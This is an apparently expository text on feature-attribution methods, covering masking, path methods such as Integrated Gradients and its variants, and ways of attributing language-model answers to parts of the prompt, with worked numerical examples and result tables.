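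The full version of DiffMask therefore trains small classifiers to predict the mask, instead of optimising a mask for each text. The classifiers use the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes at each layer. At the input layer of the digit network, DiffMask kept every digit, because nothing there showed which ones mattered. One layer later, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest.

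They found a similar difference for BERT on a question about where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl. Exact search kept little more than the answer, "Stanford University", and dropped even the question. DiffMask also highlighted the question, the word "practice" and the other places named in the passage. This is probably closer to how BERT reached its answer, but it isn't proof, because a classifier may learn from the hidden states that a token is unnecessary even if BERT never uses that information.

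### Where the search starts

A search can also work with whole regions and without gradients. *Greedy search* first reveals the region that raises the output most, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region raises it most. It can miss a pair of regions that only work together, since neither raises the output much alone. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better starting set of regions helps, using images divided into 64 superpixels.

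Two proposed methods search for a single small mask. CoPAIR merges the superpixels into larger groups, tests each group, and then tests pairs of the best groups. TRACE samples masks that show exactly k superpixels, keeps the highest-scoring masks, and makes their superpixels more likely to appear in the next round. In one calculation, the budget is five rounds of 32 masks, which take at most 160 model runs. Greedy search then ranks the remaining superpixels.

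The table gives results for correctly classified photographs. The insertion and deletion scores are the average outputs as regions are restored or removed in ranked order.

| Classifier and starting set | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101, none | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101, TRACE | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| ResNet-101, none | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
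| ResNet-101, CoPAIR | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
| ResNet-101, TRACE | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR reached an insertion score of 0.704, higher than TRACE's. With a faster but less thorough search than the greedy one, CoPAIR raised the score from 0.569 to 0.669, so a good starting point matters most when the search is weak.

TRACE picks the masks that give the highest output when only their superpixels are visible. The insertion score, which rewards the same thing, improved on both classifiers, but the deletion score got worse. The new rankings are therefore better at finding regions that are sufficient for a high output, but they are not more faithful in every respect.

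TRACE can also return its best mask without ranking anything. Gu and colleagues applied such masks to pictures about which two vision-language models had given wrong answers. Using one mask per case corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, taking 16 seconds per case on average, and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, taking 22 seconds. A high success rate is partly to be expected, because TRACE tries many masks and keeps the one that most favours the target answer. If a model wrongly says that an object is present, hiding much of the picture may also be enough to change its answer. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with the success rate of random masks of the same size.

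### Networks that output a mask

Searching separately for every image is slow. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask directly, at more than 100 images per second. They expected this to reduce artefacts too, because a trick that fools the classifier on one image is hard to learn across 250,000 images. At first, the network ignored the requested class and masked the main object. They corrected this by requesting a class absent from the image in 30% of the training examples and rewarding an empty mask in those cases.

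Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a mask network directly on insertion and deletion scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, belongs to a family called *neural explanation masks*, in which the mask network reads the classifier's internal features while the classifier stays unchanged. Ra-NEM outputs a heatmap that ranks all the pixels. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and minimises

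loss = −(probability of the original class with only the top k pixels visible)

The insertion score is this probability averaged over all k. Adding random noise to the ranking lets the network explore alternatives, and a smooth approximation of the cutoff provides gradients. The hidden pixels become black, blurred or noisy at random.

Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The first four rows show insertion minus deletion, where higher is better:

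| | Ra-NEM | RISE | Extremal Perturbations, 10% area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.436 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.474 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.384 |
| Average seconds per image | 0.004 | 12.8 | 4.7 |

Training Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. For the ResNet-50, it saves time over RISE after about 76 images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Extremal Perturbations, which is designed to find one region rather than rank every pixel.

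Ra-NEM ranked only fifth on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts the heatmap without testing any masks on the image. An analyst can catch some of these errors by running the classifier once with only the top-ranked pixels visible.

### Training on the test

For most methods, a high insertion score is some evidence that the ranking reflects the model's behaviour, but for Ra-NEM it mainly shows that training succeeded. The network can learn to raise the score in ways that don't reflect how the classifier treats the original image. For example, Ra-NEM highlighted the outline of a hammer's head but not the middle, which Møller and colleagues interpret as a sign that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But the pixels kept along the outline also form a hammer shape on the blank background, and the classifier may recognise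 that shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 can use the shape of a mask in this way.

Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM trains with random values of k and three kinds of replacement, which makes it harder to exploit any one version of the test. Ra-NEM also did well on other measures. On the ResNet-50, the prediction changed after 16.8% of the image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% in RISE's. However, this test blacks out pixels, as Ra-NEM's training also did.

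They also scrambled the classifier's weights and found that the heatmaps changed almost completely, which they take as evidence that Ra-NEM hasn't just learned to outline objects. But the mask network uses the classifier's features, so scrambling the weights would probably change its heatmaps even if it had only learned to outline objects.

Dabkowski and Gal use a more independent test. They cut out the smallest rectangle around the highlighted region, enlarge it, and check whether the classifier still recognises the object. The rectangle contains only original image content, so the mask can't add patterns to it. A classifier known to rely on a planted cue, such as a small mark in one corner, would also give a fair test.

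## Following a continuous path instead of removing features outright

Fong and Vedaldi let a mask partly hide a pixel only because gradient descent has to move in small steps. Path methods use partly hidden inputs to compute the scores. The analyst starts from a *reference*, such as a black image, gradually turns it into the actual input, and adds up how much each pixel's change contributes to the output along the way.

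### Integrated Gradients

The *gradient* of a model is a list of partial derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each is the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes slightly. An input's contribution differs from its rate, as Ancona and colleagues illustrate with a model that predicts future capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, even though the second has the higher rate and is the better place for the next dollar. To get a contribution, the analyst multiplies the rate by the difference between the input and a reference value, here zero.

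In a neural network, the gradient changes along the path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is saturated, so the gradient is zero. Multiplying it by the distance from x = 0 gives x an attribution of zero, even though x alone raised the output to 1.

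The fundamental theorem of calculus solves the problem, because the total change in a function equals the integral of its rate of change. Between 0 and 2, the rate is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average rate is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

With several inputs, let γ(α) be a path that starts at the reference r when α = 0 and ends at the input x when α = 1. The chain rule splits the rate of change into one term per input, and integrating gives

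f(x) − f(r) = Σ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(α)) × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

Each term of the sum is one input's attribution, so every path method satisfies completeness. *Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, takes the straight line from r to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(r + α(x − r)) dα

In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(r + (k/m)(x − r)), for k = 1 to m

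Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(r), so the analyst needs more steps if they don't.

One gradient calculation takes a few times as long as an ordinary model run, but it gives the derivative for every input number at once. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and 50 steps are enough to score them all. But the analyst needs access to the model's weights. The method also fails on decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

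### A model with two inputs

For f = x₁x₂², the partial derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂. On the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so the derivatives are α² and 2α². Their integrals from α = 0 to 1 are 1/3 and 2/3.

With ten steps, the sum gives 0.385 and 0.770, which add up to 1.155 instead of 1, so the completeness check detects the error. With 100 steps, the total is 1.015. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end gives a total of 0.9975 with only ten steps.

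For the function x₁x₂², the Shapley value gives each input 1/2, as it does for any two inputs that the model needs together. Masks test the model only where each input is 0 or 1, and x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂ at those points. Integrated Gradients also uses the points along the path between 0 and 1, where the output is more sensitive to x₂, so it gives x₂ more credit.

Whether that is an advantage depends on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are doses of two drugs, values between 0 and 1 do occur, so the square matters. If they record whether two words are present, the extra credit for x₂ comes from behaviour between 0 and 1, where no real input lies.

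Sundararajan and colleagues describe the Shapley value as an average over paths that change one input at a time. They compare it with Integrated Gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which limits the output along the whole path, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

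Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four other sets of axioms, each satisfied only by Integrated Gradients within a certain class of methods. Economists had known the formula since 1974 as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a way to divide the cost of a joint project.

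### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values on one path

Leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value all come from a single function. Suppose the analyst keeps each unit j with probability tⱼ, independently of the others. The expected output is

g(t₁, …, t_d) = Σ [Π tⱼ × Π (1 − tⱼ)] v(S)

The sum runs over all sets S, the first product over the units in S, and the second over the units outside it. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace this function to Guillermo Owen, who introduced it in 1972 as the *multilinear extension*. They distinguish it from the Owen value for grouped units.

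The function g is smooth even if the model is not, and it is linear in each tᵢ. Its derivative with respect to tᵢ is therefore the expected output with unit i kept, minus the expected output with unit i hidden. If all the other units have the same probability t of being kept, this sensitivity is

Dᵢ(t) = Σ tˢ (1 − t)^(d − 1 − s) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over the sets S without unit i, and s is the number of units in S.

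- At t = 1, all the other units are always present. Only v(all units) − v(all units except i) remains, which is the leave-one-out score.
- At t = 1/2, every set S has the same weight, 1/2^(d − 1). This average is the *Banzhaf value*. *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) derives it as the gradient of g at this point.
- Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, the weight of a set becomes ∫ tˢ (1 − t)^(d − 1 − s) dt = s! (d − s − 1)! / d!. These are the weights of the Shapley value.

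Integrated Gradients therefore gives the Shapley value when applied to g instead of f, along the straight line where all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1.

For the loan applicant, the sensitivities are 24 − 16t for income, 18 − 10t for savings and −10 + 6t for missed payments. At t = 1 they give the leave-one-out scores of 8, 8 and −4. At t = 1/2 they give 16, 13 and −7, which are also the averages because the sensitivities are straight lines in t. With interactions among three units, they become curves and the Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ:

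| Output is 1 when | D(t) for each unit | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three units is present | (1 − t)² | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| At least two are present | 2t(1 − t) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| All three are present | t² | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value is the same for all three models, but the curves are very different. An analyst can estimate a unit's curve by hiding different fractions of the input, for example 10%, 50% and 90% of the units, and comparing that unit's effect at each rate. An effect that appears only when most of the input is hidden suggests that other units can replace this one.

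*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) interprets the average over t as covering every value an unknown common probability might have. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which concerns scores for training examples, describes the same choice in terms of set size. The Banzhaf value gives most weight to medium-sized sets, leave-one-out uses only the largest, and the Shapley value weights all sizes equally.

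None of these weightings is always the most useful. Liu and colleagues ranked table columns, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the models. The exact Shapley ranking was the most faithful on this test in only one of the four settings where they could compute it.

### The choice of reference

The factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) in Integrated Gradients is zero wherever the input equals the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel scores zero no matter how much the model relies on it, and dark pixels tend to get small scores. The method could therefore give low scores to important pixels in a picture of a black cat or in a retinal scan, where haemorrhages appear as dark spots.

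*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) shows how the choice of reference changes the heatmap for a photograph of a baboon. With a black reference, the heatmap emphasised the light parts of the animal. With a grey copy of the photograph as the reference, it emphasised the pink face, because the two images differed only in colour. Both heatmaps are correct for the comparison being made.

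Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output close to zero and no visible content. A low output alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the reference, its features would affect the attributions.

Averaging the scores from a black and a white reference removes the blind spot, since no pixel equals both. But it doesn't always improve the results. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well the scores separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

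| Reference for Integrated Gradients | ImageNet photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.791 |

The order reverses between the two datasets, and the measure scores agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the reference as a setting with its own assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the reference with the heatmap.

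*Expected Gradients* draws many references from the training data instead of picking one. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) gives the procedure, which is to draw a random training example r and a random α between 0 and 1, compute (xᵢ − rᵢ) times the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from r to the input x, and average over many draws. The scores then add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the training data. A black pixel can now get credit, because most training photographs aren't black in that position.

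When the path runs from one photograph to another, its midpoint is one picture laid transparently over the other, and the model may react to objects from both. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports that Expected Gradients assigns too much importance to the background, while Integrated Gradients with a black reference assigns too little to dark pixels.

### Sharpening a blurred image

*Blur Integrated Gradients* (Blur IG), by Xu and colleagues, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a separate reference. To score a pixel, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in that pixel at each stage of sharpening, then adds up the results.

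The path uses blur because an intermediate image should contain less information than the original and nothing new. Gaussian blur never creates a new light or dark spot and never makes an existing one stand out more. It is the only kind of smoothing that meets this condition and a few others, such as treating all directions alike. A random-noise reference adds spots, which can produce high scores where the image shows nothing relevant.

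Where the scores build up along the path also shows how much detail the model needs. Most of the score for a steel arch bridge appeared while the image was still fairly blurred, whereas for a Maltese dog it appeared only near the end, probably because the classifier distinguishes breeds by fine detail.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the intermediate images look natural to a classifier by recording the last wrong class it predicted before settling on the right one. The average distance between the two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for Integrated Gradients with a noise reference. For lemons, the last wrong class with Blur IG was most often "ping-pong ball". So blur can create evidence for an object that isn't there, even though it adds no new spots.

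In practice, Blur IG also uses the most blurred image as a reference. Anything the model still detects in that image receives no attribution, so the analyst should check that the model's output for it is close to zero.

On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG separated the object from the background slightly better than Integrated Gradients with a black reference (0.738 against 0.710). On retinal scans the difference was only 0.003. In one scan, Integrated Gradients with a noise reference highlighted a bright spot caused by the camera, and Blur IG did not. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage of Blur IG. But if the model had used the spot, an explanation that left it out would be wrong.

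### Avoiding noise along the path

Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients often have high scores scattered over irrelevant parts of an image. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced some of this noise to the straight path. In one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients remained large. The pixels' contributions in that stretch add up to nearly zero, as completeness requires, but individual pixels can still have large positive or negative contributions. Since the gradients at different points on the path are similar, each pixel's contributions build up along the path instead of cancelling.

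*Guided IG* uses the model's gradients to determine the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that haven't reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest derivatives. Since each step depends on the gradients from the one before, the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

Guided IG raised the object-separation score from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet with an Inception network. On 165 retinal scans, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, probably because the path strayed too far from the straight line. Forcing the path back to the line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863.

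The rule for choosing pixels can also distort the scores. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + 2x₂, capped at 1, and the input is (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Guided IG raises x₁ first because its derivative is smaller. The output then reaches its cap before x₂ changes, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, even though x₂ has the larger coefficient.

### Paths between words

For text, Integrated Gradients scores each number in a token's embedding, and the analyst adds these scores to get the token's score. Sundararajan and colleagues start from an all-zero embedding. They admit this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings.

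They applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The scores showed that the classifier used sensible cues, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

The intermediate points on the path are a bigger problem for text than for images. A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but an embedding halfway between "dreadful" and zero doesn't correspond to any word. The model never encountered it in training, so the gradient there may be a poor guide to how the model handles real text.

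*Discretised Integrated Gradients*, which Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed in 2021, bends the path so that its points lie close to the embeddings of real words. The points don't match those embeddings exactly because the method adjusts them so that each number in the embedding moves in only one direction along the path. The words near the path may also make no sense in the sentence.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients*, which Joseph Enguehard proposed in 2023, moves one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to the word's own. The rest of the sentence stays unchanged, so the context keeps its meaning. But before any rescaling, the scores of the embedding's components add up to the word's leave-one-out score, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. That score is the output on the full text minus the output with that word masked.

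Ancona and colleagues had already expressed leave-one-out as a path integral in which only one feature changes. An analyst who needs only one score per word can therefore get each score from a single run with that word masked, without gradients. The sequential version also shares the weakness of leave-one-out when two words carry the same information.

### Reveal-IG: a path through distributions

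All these path methods run the model on a single input at each point of a path. Reveal-IG, introduced in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), instead uses a distribution of inputs at each point and explains the change in the model's average output.

For images, each colour value i of each pixel has a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The path starts with μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, which is random noise with the same average and spread as the colours of typical photographs. It ends with μᵢ at the actual value and σᵢ = 0.25, which is the photograph with some noise added. If G is the average output over images drawn from these distributions, the score is

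aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [(∂G/∂μᵢ) × (dμᵢ/dt) + (∂G/∂ℓᵢ) × (dℓᵢ/dt)] dt, where ℓᵢ = ln σᵢ²

The first term is the effect of moving the average towards the actual value, and the second is the effect of reducing the uncertainty. Murphy and Shrestha use 50 steps and draw ten random images at each. Like the Shapley value, Reveal-IG averages over unknown content, but it reveals each unit gradually instead of all at once, as a mask does.

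They first compared the methods on functions of two inputs, where one picture can show all the scores. Integrated Gradients produced what they call "shadows", where a small bump in the function near the reference changed the scores of all the points behind it, however far away. To isolate the effect, they kept the input fixed and moved a bump around a circle. The scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the reference and the input. Reveal-IG had a weaker shadow, because its early distributions average the output over a wide area.

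SHAP produced a different artefact. On a function made of circular rings, which looks the same from every direction, its scores contained extra patterns aligned with the two axes. Murphy and Shrestha suspected that these patterns came from revealing each input in one jump. When they divided each jump into smaller steps and averaged over the possible orders, the patterns faded towards the level seen with Reveal-IG. They are less clearly errors than the shadows, since the Shapley value is meant to reveal inputs one by one.

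### Results on ImageNet

Murphy and Shrestha then explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The first two measures in each half of the table are the insertion score minus the deletion score, first with pixels ranked by the absolute value of their scores, then with only positive scores counted. The third measure, from Ancona and colleagues, is the correlation between the summed scores of random sets of pixels and the effect of removing them. Higher is better for all three. *Integrated Decision Gradients* is a variant that gives more weight to the parts of the path where the output changes quickly.

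| Method | ResNet: size | ResNet: positive | ResNet: correlation | ViT: size | ViT: positive | ViT: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.025 |
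| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.377 | 0.495 | 0.081 |

Reveal-IG does much better than Blur IG when the sign of the scores matters, but Blur IG is about as good when only their size matters. This suggests that Reveal-IG is better at separating pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it. The insertion and deletion tests replace missing pixels with blurred ones, and Blur IG's path also starts from a blurred image, so the tests should not put Blur IG at a disadvantage.

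The correlations are very low, however. Even a correlation of 0.08 means that the scores explain less than 1% of the variation in the effect of removing random pixels. Reveal-IG is the best of the path methods on this measure, but none of them comes close to predicting the effect of removing a given set of pixels.

Much of the lead also depends on the noise left at the end of the path. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the final σ from 0.25 to 1/256, the ResNet's result for positive scores fell from 0.234 to 0.124, not far above Guided IG. They compared the settings on the same kind of test that they report, but every setting they tried still beat the other methods on this measure. With σ = 0.25, the scores add up to the change in the model's average output on noisy copies of the photograph rather than its output on the photograph itself. An analyst who uses this setting should check that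 the model still recognises the noisy copies.

Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per explanation on the ResNet, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients. It also treats pixels as independent, so its random images contain grainy noise that real photographs rarely have.

The tests compare Reveal-IG with mask-based methods on three tabular datasets but not on images. For tabular data, Reveal-IG draws values from the training data and gradually favours those close to the actual value, so it needs only the model's outputs and also works on decision trees. On all three datasets, KernelSHAP was slightly better at predicting which features raise or lower the output. Reveal-IG's scores changed less when the input changed slightly, but one explanation took about 1.5 seconds on one of the datasets, compared with a few milliseconds for KernelSHAP.

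### When to use a path method

A path method is a good choice when the analyst has the model's weights and wants a score for every pixel, because the number of passes through the model depends on the number of steps rather than the number of pixels. It also suits inputs whose intermediate values are meaningful, such as brightness, temperature or income. Completeness is useful when the output is an amount to divide among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums.

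Masking is better if the analyst can get only outputs from the model, or if the units are words or sentences. With 15 sentences or fewer, the analyst can compute exact Shapley values from masks, without using embeddings that correspond to no word. Masking also directly measures how the output changes when a certain region or sentence is removed. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether removing a pixel would raise or lower the output.

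An analyst can also combine the two approaches by computing Integrated Gradients once, adding up the pixel scores within each segment of the image, and then masking the few segments with the highest totals to check whether the output falls. Grouping the scores reduces some of the pixel noise but can also blur small details. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests, a method that groups Integrated Gradients scores into segments raised the result on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.765 but lowered it on retinal scans from 0.833 to 0.793.

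## Explaining the output of a large language model

A classifier returns a probability that the analyst can compare across masks, but when a language model writes an answer, the analyst first has to turn the text into a number. One way is to keep the original answer and calculate its probability with part of the prompt masked. Another is to let the model answer the masked prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

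### Scoring a fixed answer

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. To score an existing answer, the analyst places it after the prompt, runs the model, and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer:

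log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies leave-one-out to the log-probability of the model's original answer. A sentence's score is the drop in that log-probability when the sentence is removed from the context. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the sentence halves the answer's probability. ContextCite also scores the original answer, but it uses log-odds and fits a surrogate model.

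### Comparing new answers

*TokenSHAP*, which Roni Goldshmidt and Miriam Horovicz proposed in 2024, needs only text. It hides random sets of tokens in the prompt, runs the model on each shortened prompt, and compares each new answer with the original, for example by the words they share. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is in the prompt minus the average similarity when it is not. The same difference of means determines the ranking in RISE, so the score can differ from the Shapley value.

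### A short prompt scored both ways

An imaginary model receives the prompt "The meeting has moved to Friday. Answer briefly. When is the meeting?" and answers "On Friday". The analyst keeps the question and masks the other two sentences. To compare two answers, the analyst divides the number of words they share by the square root of the product of the answers' lengths in words. If no word repeats within an answer, this equals the cosine similarity of their word counts.

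| Sentences kept | P("On") | P("Friday") after "On" | Log-probability of "On Friday" | New answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.33 | On Friday | 1 |
| Only "moved to Friday" | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.41 | The meeting is on Friday | 0.63 |
| Only "Answer briefly" | 0.50 | 0.20 | −2.30 | I don't know | 0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.20 | −4.61 | I don't know when the meeting is | 0 |

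With log-probability as the value function, the Shapley value is 2.19 for "Answer briefly" and 2.09 for the sentence about Friday. With similarity, the values are 0.18 and 0.82. The order reverses because log-probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. Without the instruction, the model still gives the right day, but in a full sentence, so the exact words "On Friday" become unlikely.

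If the analyst wants to know what determined the day, it is better to score only the token "Friday". The sentence about Friday then gets ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50, and the instruction gets 0.

Using similarity leads to different mistakes. If the model had guessed "On Monday" when the fact was missing, the similarity would have been 0.5, not far below the 0.63 for the correct answer written as a full sentence. Comparing embeddings instead of words handles paraphrases better, but it may place "On Monday" close to "On Friday".

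### Access and randomness

To score a fixed answer, the analyst needs the model's probabilities for tokens that the model did not write itself. These are easy to get from a model running on the analyst's own computer. A commercial interface may not provide them, because it may return only text, or only the probabilities of tokens that the model has just written. Comparing new answers works with any interface but is slower, because the model has to write each new answer token by token, whereas it can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

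Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. An analyst who compares new answers can average the similarity scores of several answers for each mask, or set the model to always choose the most probable token. It also helps to measure how similar repeated answers to the complete prompt are to each other. If their average similarity is 0.8, a mask that gives 0.78 has probably removed nothing important.

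Scoring a fixed answer involves no random sampling, but that answer is only one of many the model might have written. For this reason, when Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) used random sampling in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent answer. They also note that log-probabilities can vary slightly between identical runs on a graphics card, because the order of additions affects the rounding. Very small scores may therefore be noise.

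*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains an answer without running the language model. The method uses many of the model's prompts and answers to train a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the few prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the answer, and can explain a new answer in one pass. But a sentence can match an answer without having caused it, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal. The method is therefore better used to choose candidate sentences, which can then be tested by masking.

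### Cutting the cost for long prompts

Leave-one-out on a text of 100 sentences takes 101 runs, each over almost the whole text. AttriBoT reduces this computation with a few shortcuts that can be combined.

*Caching* reuses earlier computation. In most language models, the internal values for a token do not depend on later tokens, so an analyst who removes sentence 60 can reuse the stored values for the first 59 sentences. On average this saves about half the computation. The measured speed-up was 1.6-fold, and the scores changed only through rounding.

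*Hierarchical pruning* is hierarchical grouping in which the analyst deletes the low-scoring paragraphs before scoring the remaining sentences. Suppose the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs and the analyst keeps two. The model processes 10 × 90 = 900 sentences to score the paragraphs and 20 × 19 = 380 to score the remaining sentences, for a total of 1,280. Ordinary leave-one-out requires it to process 100 × 99 = 9,900, almost eight times as many.

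A *stand-in model* is a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one calculates how the probability of that answer changes. The analyst can use these scores directly, or use them only to select the best candidates for the large model to rescore.

Liu and colleagues checked the assumptions behind these shortcuts on HotpotQA questions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the large model:

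| Shortcut | Speed-up expected from the amount of computation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs first | About 8-fold in the example above | Paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed scores of their sentences |
| 8-billion-parameter model | About 9-fold | Scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's |
| 1-billion-parameter model | About 70-fold | Scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the large model's |
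| 8-billion model selects ten sentences, large model scores them | About 8-fold for 100 sentences | The ten included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores |

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining an answer could take about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. At a 300-fold speed-up, the ranking's average precision, measured against sentences that people had marked as important, fell by only 10%. Liu and colleagues report that the shortcuts preserved agreement with the large model's own scores less well. That agreement matters more when the aim is to explain the model.

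A small model is most likely to mislead when the large one behaves unusually. If only the large model follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the small model may give that instruction a low score. Pruning can also distort scores if two paragraphs state the same fact. Leave-one-out undervalues both paragraphs, so the first stage may discard both. If it keeps only one, the fact looks more important in the shortened text than it was in the original.

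### Replacing words in a prompt

*ReAGent*, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed in 2024, replaces words instead of deleting them. It repeatedly picks some of the prompt's tokens at random and swaps in alternatives that RoBERTa predicts from the context. After each swap, it runs the language model, measures how much the probability of the next token has changed, and updates the scores of the replaced tokens. The scores can depend on how many tokens the analyst chooses to replace at a time and how many rounds the analyst runs.

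Shilpika and colleagues instead average over every token in the vocabulary and use the explained model itself to judge which ones are plausible. For a prompt p and a fixed answer r, the score of the token in position i is

Aᵢ = ln [P(r | p) / Σ B(w) P(r | p with w in position i)]

The sum runs over all tokens w. The weight B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. Language models only provide the probability of a token given the text before it, so the method computes B(w) with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of w given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later prompt tokens given the earlier tokens and w, then divides by the sum of this product over all possible tokens.

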